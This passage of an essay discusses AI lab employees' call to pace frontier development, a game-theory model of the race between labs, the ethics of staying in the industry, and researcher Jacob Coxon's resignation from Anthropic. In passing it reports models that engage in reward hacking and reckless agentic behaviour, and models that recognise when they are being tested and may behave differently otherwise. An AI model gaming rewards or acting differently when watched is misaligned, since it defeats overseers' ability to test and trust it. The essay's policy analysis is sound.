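Some people alarmed about AI found the statement's wording too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, objected to the opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately restrained so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time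 to act. A stronger statement would probably have had fewer signatories, including fewer executives.

### What followed the letter

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees behind "Right to Warn" had demanded something that their employers might not want to give, while Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the new statement two years later were agreeing with their employer. The companies' support gave the request a better chance in Washington, but it also made signing weaker evidence that an employee would make a personal sacrifice.

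A month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model that it told reporters was significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. This did not contradict the statement, because nobody had promised to wait. In early September, Pachocki wrote that more powerful AI would be needed to make later AI safe. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Pachocki also called a race towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies.

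In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to work together to pace development, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The labs' employees had instead asked a government to arrange a slowdown. The employees had a fair point, because competitors who agree among themselves to limit what they develop may break competition law, which gives companies a reason to want the government involved. But the legislators did too, since governments know far less than the labs do about when a slowdown would be needed.

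In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) tried to say what governments would need to know. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. The 22 authors included Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, both signatories, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

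Whether that could happen depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. As AI systems improve, they provide more research labour, but new discoveries also become harder to make. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from past data for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

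Other obstacles may well hinder an explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed on whether a shortage would prevent an explosion. They also regard the estimates of *r* as very uncertain. Most of the data that would settle these questions exist only inside the companies, so their first recommendation is that governments consider requiring standard reports on how far each company has automated its research and how it supervises the systems involved.

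A company can publish such figures without anyone's permission, and some already publish a few of them. Executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier" can therefore do part of what it calls for without waiting for a treaty. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, similarly said in his comment on the statement that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government became involved.

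### Why a company might not slow down alone

The argument for continuing to build is that if careful people stop, less careful people will carry on, so only a common rule would reduce the danger. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it takes business worth 3 points from the other. Each company that races also raises the chance of a disaster, which lowers both companies' expected scores by 1 point each.

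| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| A races | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A ends up 2 points better off by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each loses 2 points, although neither would have lost any if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles what happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. No other company had been bound by that promise.

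If a regulator fined any company more than 2 points for racing, slowing down would be the better choice for both. But if the regulator caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed 4 points. Verification therefore matters a great deal to the proposal, so the lab researcher's doubts about it are serious.

Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the United States and China knows that everyone else wants to slow down too. That would be true if each company preferred to slow down whenever the others did, because it would then need only reassurance that they would. In the table, however, A gains most by racing against a rival that has slowed, so reassurance doesn't help. But real companies make this choice repeatedly, and A may keep to an agreement if it expects B to resume racing as soon as A cheats. For this to work,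 B must be able to see what A is doing.

The size of the danger makes a surprising difference. Let *g* be the business a company gains by racing alone and *c* the expected cost to each company from the danger that one racing company adds. Racing is the better choice only if

*g* > *c*.

If *c* is larger than *g*, a company does best to slow down even when its rival races. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who believes that, and thinks her own company is responsible for much of the danger, can't use this table to defend racing, because no amount of business would justify that risk. She has to argue instead that her company adds little to the danger, or reduces it by keeping a less careful company out of first place.

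The table also includes only the companies' gains and losses. Most of the people a disaster would harm own no shares in either company and have no say in the choice. So racing may be wrong even if it is in a company's interest.

### Whether "someone else would build it" is an excuse

Individuals can make the same argument. An engineer may say that if she resigned, her employer would hire somebody else, who might care less about safety. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them, and he knows that if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A simple count of consequences favours accepting. Williams thought this left out the fact that George is responsible for what he does himself in a way that he isn't for what his rival does.

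One objection is that the argument can excuse almost anyone. A burglar could say that the door was open and another thief would have come along. The engineer can reply that the harm would be worse without her, whereas the burglar claims only that it would happen anyway. Her claim is stronger, and it commits her to being more careful than her replacement would be. Her good intentions make no difference to the model unless she does things the replacement would not, such as refusing to start a training run until someone has checked its rewards for flaws.

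Her claim also depends on how easily the company could replace her. A junior programmer's departure might delay a project by a few weeks, but a leading researcher is much harder to replace, as the very high pay labs offer them suggests. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the employees who worry most are also the ones who can least convincingly say that someone else would do their work.

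Another reply to the engineer is that each of several thousand employees can truthfully say the company would continue without her, but it could not continue if they all left. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act makes a noticeable difference. This answers the problem of many hands as far as wrongdoing is concerned, but it is less help in deciding what to do, because one employee who stops achieves little unless others join her.

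Careful people may also speed up the race. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has long presented itself as the more responsible developer, but its models gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Every company can believe it is the most responsible, and if four companies race for that reason, at least three are mistaken and may not know it.

Defenders of staying in the race can answer that a company without frontier models has little influence over how others build them. Anthropic could study reward hacking and reckless agents closely because it had models that behaved that way, and its published results are available to its competitors. This benefit is a stronger reason to keep up with competitors than to get ahead of them, since a company that wanted only to study dangerous behaviour and influence the rules could perhaps do so from slightly behind.

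Anyone who justifies their work by pointing to a race should keep checking that the race is still what they thought it was. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up the attempt. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason.

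### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 and announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported two days later that more than 150 million people had viewed his post, though that figure probably includes repeat views by many people.

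Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to win the AI race. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business making. He argued that rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way, and he didn't think anyone had grounds for that confidence.

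In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that competition would eventually lead it to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said that models now commonly recognise when people are testing them, which makes it harder to learn how they behave the rest of the time. He thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead.

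The resignation cost him money because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, as sceptics often do with alarming statements from AI companies, but it doesn't make him right.

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and stayed in their jobs. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors.

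All three could be acting consistently, because they did different jobs. Coxon helped make models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. Hubinger and Marks study how models go wrong, so if they left, Anthropic would lose people who might notice problems. Their case for staying is good as long as the company acts on what they find, but it would be weaker if their work mainly reassured customers and investors.

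Forlini criticised Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger. That is a little unfair. Coxon thought the Hugging Face breach had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to pace their work, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he didn't explain how either would work, and most of his readers could do nothing about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising legislation to pause AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

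An employee who resigns draws attention but loses her access to the models and her influence over colleagues. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. Leike made a similar appeal to OpenAI's staff when he left in 2024. He then joined Anthropic, and in July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier" as well.

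In his final appeal, Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Employees who make demands together have much more power than one who leaves. OpenAI's staff won Altman's return in November 2023 after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Researchers could make a similar threat about safety, for instance by promising to stop work on self-improving systems if half of their colleagues made the same promise. The promise would be easy to make because nobody would have to act until enough others had agreed. Unlike a request to the government, it would commit the people who signed it.
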